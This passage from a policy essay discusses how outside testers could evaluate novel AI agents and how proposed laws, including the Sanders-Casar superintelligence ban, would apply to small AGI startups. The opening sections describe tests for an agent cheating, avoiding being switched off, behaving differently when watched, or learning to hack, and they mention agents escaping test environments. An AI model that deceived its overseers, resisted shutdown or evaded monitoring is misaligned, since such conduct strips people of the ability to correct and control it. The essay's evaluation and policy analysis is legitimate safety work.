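| Describe a situation in which it could cheat or avoid being switched off | Build the situation, with a working off switch or a faulty score sensor, and watch |
| Read its written reasoning for signs of deception | Record the outcomes it predicts, or examine its internal numbers |
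| Compare what people can do with and without its help | Run the same trial with people operating the robot or planner |

A substitute for written reasoning would be easiest to build for LeCun's planner. Testers could save the planner's predictions and the scores it used to compare plans, then check whether it chose a plan that it predicted would hurt someone. These records would be better evidence than a language model's written reasoning in one respect, because the planner actually uses them to decide. Someone would still have to translate the predicted states into terms people understand. For Ndea's system, testers could read the finished programs, at least while they were short.

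A superlearner would be harder to test. Testers could start with a fact they control, such as whether another agent is watching. They would run thousands of simulated scenes, half of them with a watcher, and train a small network, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from the superlearner's internal numbers alone. If the probe was right 95 percent of the time, the superlearner would almost certainly be keeping track of watchers. That would not prove that watchers changed its behaviour, so the testers would next have to alter those internal numbers to make a watched scene look unwatched to the superlearner, and see whether it acted differently.

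This takes much more work than reading a written chain of thought. Testers can also look only for things they have thought of, while a chain of thought sometimes reveals a plan that nobody suspected.

Translating a test into a format that a learning agent can use would not show what the agent could later learn to do. Testers of language models look for a model's best performance by improving the instructions and giving it tools. The Future of Life Institute has a separate indicator for how openly companies describe this work. An agent that has never seen a computer network will fail any hacking test, yet it might learn to break in after a week of practice. Testers would therefore need to let it practise in a closed simulator and measure how long it takes to learn.

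Suppose one version of an agent needs 10,000 hours of simulated practice to break into a simple network, the next needs 1,000 and the one after that needs 100. All three would score zero if tested on the first day. A developer who measured practice times would see that each version learned about ten times faster than the last, and that a fourth might need only about 10 hours. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns, which would be a better basis for testing these agents than a list of their present skills.

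To run these experiments, outside testers would also need access to Ineffable's simulator and many of its chips, whereas they can question a language model over the internet. Nobody can currently compel the company to provide this access, so testers would need its consent.

### The British government as an investor

The British government is better placed than most outsiders to ask Ineffable to let it test the company's agents. It owns part of Ineffable, offers it time on public supercomputers, and runs the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models from the large laboratories. No arrangement for the institute to test Ineffable's agents is publicly known.

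Ministers could start by letting Ineffable use the supercomputers on condition that the institute may examine any agent trained there. This would not require a new law, and it would give the institute early experience with agents that learn without human data. Silver could also benefit, because an independent version of his simulation test would be more credible than his own report of it.

The drawback is that the government would profit if Ineffable succeeded. An earlier version of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, addresses a similar problem in its audit rules. It bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and forbids any payment that depends on the result. A British agency could hardly meet the first condition while the state owned shares. The conflict is fairly mild, because the government's stake is small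 and civil servants at the institute do not manage it. Publishing the test methods and having a second group repeat the work would address most of it.

### Bills aimed at the research itself

Some lawmakers want to regulate AI before anyone deploys it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would reach a secretive startup much more easily than existing laws do.

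*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what most people call AGI. Ndea and Keen, which talk about building AGI and not superintelligence, would therefore be pursuing something illegal, and so would LeCun if he achieved human-level AI. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so Chollet could not avoid the ban by arguing that his system is a tool without goals.

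The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, whether inside a company or outside it. The bill describes these as traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article, describes two of them. One is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the other concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers.

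AMI's maze robot has neither of these traits. Ineffable is a harder case. If Junhyuk Oh built another AI there that discovers learning algorithms, and it greatly sped up the company's research, that AI would have the first trait before it had learned to do anything else. The ban on funding could then matter more than the ban on development, because Ineffable is in London but its investors Sequoia and Lightspeed are American.

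Reason objects that the sponsors' own description of current AI implies that the bill would outlaw models already in use. That would not trouble everyone, since the sponsors want to pause advanced AI. The article also objects that criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison according to the sponsors' summary, would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A researcher needs to know whether an experiment is a crime before running it, and "could lead to" superintelligence is a poor guide because someone could say it of Keen's research on forgetting.

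Gary Marcus has doubted language models for years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban on superintelligence by one country alone. He supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. The bill's sponsors also want international agreements, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that British legislators have a bill of their own.

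Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He hopes some Republicans would support it. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also urges Congress to act on automated AI research. A law limited to recursive self-improvement would not affect most of the four companies' present work. It would still have to distinguish a system that improves its successor from the ordinary software that engineers use to tune a network. The September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

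### Present ability or stated ambition?

Whether today's laws apply to a company depends mostly on what it has already done, such as how much computing it has used or how much it has sold. So they barely apply to Ineffable, which has raised $1.1 billion to build superintelligence. Whether this is a mistake depends on how early outsiders need to know about a dangerous system and how much of a burden it would be to tell them.

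The best argument for waiting to regulate these companies is that their current systems are harmless. Keen, for example, has a robot that plays old video games. Rules written now might require tests that make no sense for the system that eventually works, and the paperwork would take small teams' time away from research. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

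Companies can also easily hide their ambitions. If companies had to register after announcing that they were building AGI, founders would stop using the term. LeCun already rejects it, although he wants to reach human-level AI. Honest companies would have more obligations than evasive ones, and inspectors would spend time on products that barely work because a few companies had exaggerated.

However, a test of what a system can do now works only if somebody runs it. A company below the thresholds has no duty to look for dangerous abilities, so it could build a system that has them without knowing. If progress is sudden, as Byrnes expects, regulators might have less than two years between the first good result and a system nobody can control, and legislatures often need that long to pass a bill. New York's RAISE Act took more than nine months to go from the legislature's first vote to the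 governor's signature on the final version, and it will take effect nine months after that.

A legal test can sometimes also rely on a company's intentions. SB 53 already covers a company that has begun training and "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations. That works because the intention concerns a number, which appears in budgets and chip contracts. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for any company that has raised more than, say, $500 million mainly to develop general AI, whatever its method. The rule would cover both AMI and Ineffable, and neither could easily deny it, because they told their investors what the money was for.

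The duties in such a rule would matter as much as which companies it covered. Making AMI pay for a full audit of a maze robot would be hard to justify. But a company with a billion dollars can tell a government what kind of system it is training, name a contact and report any agent that gets out of its test environment. Heavier duties, such as outside testing and protection against theft, could begin when an agent reached a set level of measured ability or learned new tasks fast enough. On balance, this seems better than waiting for revenue or release, since a harmless company would lose at most a few days each year.

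Ndea, Keen and Byrnes's small group with ten chips would all fall below a funding threshold of that size. Outsiders would probably hear about a breakthrough in such a group only if one of its members told them. The state laws protect some employees who report problems, but only at frontier developers. The earlier version of the Illinois bill protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. A startup with no safety staff might have no one who qualified, even if it crossed every threshold. Legislators could extend the protection to anyone who works on AI at a company of any size, without having to predict which method will succeed.
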